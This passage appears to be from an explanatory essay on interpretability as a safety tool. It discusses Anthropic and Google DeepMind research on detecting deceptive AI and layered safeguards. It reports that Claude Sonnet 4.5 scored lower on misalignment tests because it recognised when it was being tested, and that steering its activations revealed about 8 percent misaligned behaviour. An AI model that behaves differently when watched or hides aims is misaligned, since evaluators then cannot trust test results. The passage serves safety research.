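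Such a scan could miss some problems and still meet the goal, and Amodei wrote that progress was not all-or-nothing. But he also hoped that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks. That is much closer to a claim about the whole model, since an attacker needs only one jailbreak that the developers missed. Anthropic had found about 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, which would be about 3 percent of the total if, as he estimated, even a small model might contain a billion or more.

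Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted over the past year toward research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on monitoring for misalignment that models don't express in words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic science. Neither the monitoring nor the search for causes requires an account of the whole model. A reliable scan may still be possible, but 2027 is only weeks away and more of the team's effort is going into narrower problems.

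Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had already made a similar change. He told Wiblin that neither interpretability nor any other method can reliably find deceptive AI. He therefore wants developers to combine several imperfect safeguards, so one may catch what another misses. He also thinks detecting deception with medium reliability would be incredibly helpful.

In tests before release, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0 percent because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on two prompts, one implying a test and the other a conversation with a real user. For example, if the activations were (3, 1) for the test and (1, 1) for the real user, the team would subtract the difference, (2, 0), from the model's activations during later tests. Subtracting the actual difference raised the rate of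 misaligned behaviour to about 8 percent.

The researchers understood very little of Sonnet 4.5, but they showed that a reassuring result was wrong. The direction the team subtracted may also have contained concepts related to misalignment, and so caused some of the bad behaviour. Nanda, Engels and colleagues mention this other explanation but doubt it. Partial understanding made the tests more informative, but the 8 percent figure covers only the situations that Anthropic tested and doesn't show what the model would do elsewhere.

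Wiblin put the case for near-complete understanding to Nanda. Even if researchers understood 90 or 99 percent of a model, the deception could be in the rest, and a new model might deceive people in a way no earlier one had. This seems right as an argument about proof, but less complete understanding can still be useful. In the example with 1,000 models, a search with a 90 percent chance of finding an aim left a risk of 1.1 percent. Suppose a second, independent check would catch half of the aims the first one missed. If it also finds nothing, the risk falls to about 0.55 percent.

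As with several AI readers, the second check helps less if it tends to miss the same aims as the first, for example because both are bad at spotting subtle deception. Sonnet 4.5 is encouraging because the behavioural tests and the work on activations had different weaknesses.

How much remaining risk is acceptable depends on what the model will do. A developer might reasonably accept a half-percent chance of a hidden aim in a model that drafts emails but can't send them. The same chance would be much harder to justify in a model that trains its successors, because a single failure could affect every later model.
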